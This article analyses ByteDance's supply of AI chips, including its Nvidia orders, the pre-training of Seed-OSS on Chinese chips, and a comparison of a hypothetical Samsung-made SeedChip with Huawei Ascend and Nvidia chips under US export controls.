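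Because Chinese suppliers could not deliver enough chips, ByteDance kept looking for Nvidia's. It planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to an October article on the Chinese site Huxiu. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies also ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards that month, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. ByteDance's share is unknown, but the size of the order suggests that the Chinese chips it bought still fell well short of its needs.

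### Training Seed-OSS on Chinese chips

In early December, Zhu Wenjia, a senior manager at Seed, said ByteDance had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Zhu said the experience would help Seed train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Eastmoney's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026).

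ByteDance released Seed-OSS in August 2025. The model has 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that can do 300 trillion operations a second and spends 40 per cent of its time on useful work would need 250,000 days for this. About 2,800 such chips could finish in three months. Zhu did not name the chip or say how many were used, but ByteDance could have done the work with a small part of its 2024 Ascend order.

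This is good evidence that ByteDance's engineers could keep a cluster of Chinese chips running long enough to train a useful model, but weaker evidence about the company's largest models. Zhu estimated that leading foreign laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as Seed-OSS. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes a planned model with about 140 times as many parameters as Seed-OSS, though it would probably use only a fraction of them for each token. Zhu said only that Chinese chips "may" provide key support for large-scale training in the future.

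Shen (2026) reported in June, in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, that other Chinese laboratories were also moving early stages of training to domestic chips. So Chinese chips can probably take over more of ByteDance's training, which would free its Nvidia chips for the largest models.

We can't tell from Zhu's remarks whether Chinese chips make Doubao's answers cheaper. A chip that is good enough for training can still be expensive to use for decoding. To compare inference costs, we would need each chip's token output, price and power use, and ByteDance has published none of these for its Chinese chips.

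DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model uses more than 98 per cent of the computing power of Huawei's 950DT chip in the main steps of both prefill and decode, according to a Citic Securities report that Yicai cites. Citic adds that the hardware still trails advanced foreign chips. At that utilisation, DeepSeek's programmers can get little more out of the chip, so further large improvements will have to come from better hardware or from models that need less work per token.

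### Chinese chips compared with a Samsung-made SeedChip

The table compares speeds with the best SeedChip that Samsung could probably have made without a US licence in February 2026. The Huawei memory speeds are the ones the company announced in September 2025. The last column gives the upper limit on speed for one user of the 20-gigabyte model.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory speed | Tokens per second |
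|---|---|---|---|
| SeedChip, hypothetical | Just under 1,600 | 2.5 terabytes a second | 125 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 terabytes a second | 80 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 terabytes a second | 200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 terabytes a second | 240 |

Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts (prefill), which it would do about five times as fast as this SeedChip. SeedChip would be better at producing answers (decode). If a 950PR costs 60,000 yuan, SeedChip would be the cheaper way to decode at any price below about 94,000 yuan. ByteDance could sensibly have used both, with the 950PR for prefill and SeedChip for decode. The 950DT is a stronger competitor because it is good at both tasks, and software for it was already available by December.

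Huawei also has an advantage in software. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek released a full set of tools for Ascend chips in September, matching those it had earlier released for Nvidia's. ByteDance can build on that work, whereas it would have to write SeedChip's basic software itself. But every additional supplier gives ByteDance's engineers another kind of chip to support, so a single in-house design used in large numbers would be simpler to maintain than small batches from Iluvatar, Kunlunxin and others.

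A Chinese-made chip does not need a US licence to cross a border, whereas since November there has been a serious risk that any Samsung-made SeedChip would. Chinese-made chips still carry some legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei chips without permission could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D, which are older than the 950. Washington can do little to stop a data centre in China from running Ascend chips, but US penalties could reach ByteDance's businesses abroad.

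ByteDance planned to spend more on in-house AI chips in 2027 while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, according to two sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The company had not decided how much of its Nvidia budget to move because it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the November rules. The article does not mention SeedChip or identify the factory that would make the in-house chips.

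If Samsung cannot get a licence, SMIC is the obvious alternative for SeedChip, though nobody has reported such a plan. ByteDance's engineers would have to redo the layout for SMIC's process. The US limit on transistors would no longer restrict the design, but ByteDance would lose access to Samsung's HBM.

A move to SMIC would also remove one of the project's main benefits, which is that chips from Samsung would add to those ByteDance could get from Chinese suppliers. At SMIC, SeedChip would compete for wafers with Cambricon and other Chinese designers, so each wafer ByteDance won could mean fewer chips from the companies it already buys from. ByteDance would gain only if SeedChip did more of its work per wafer than those companies' chips do, or if SMIC expanded.
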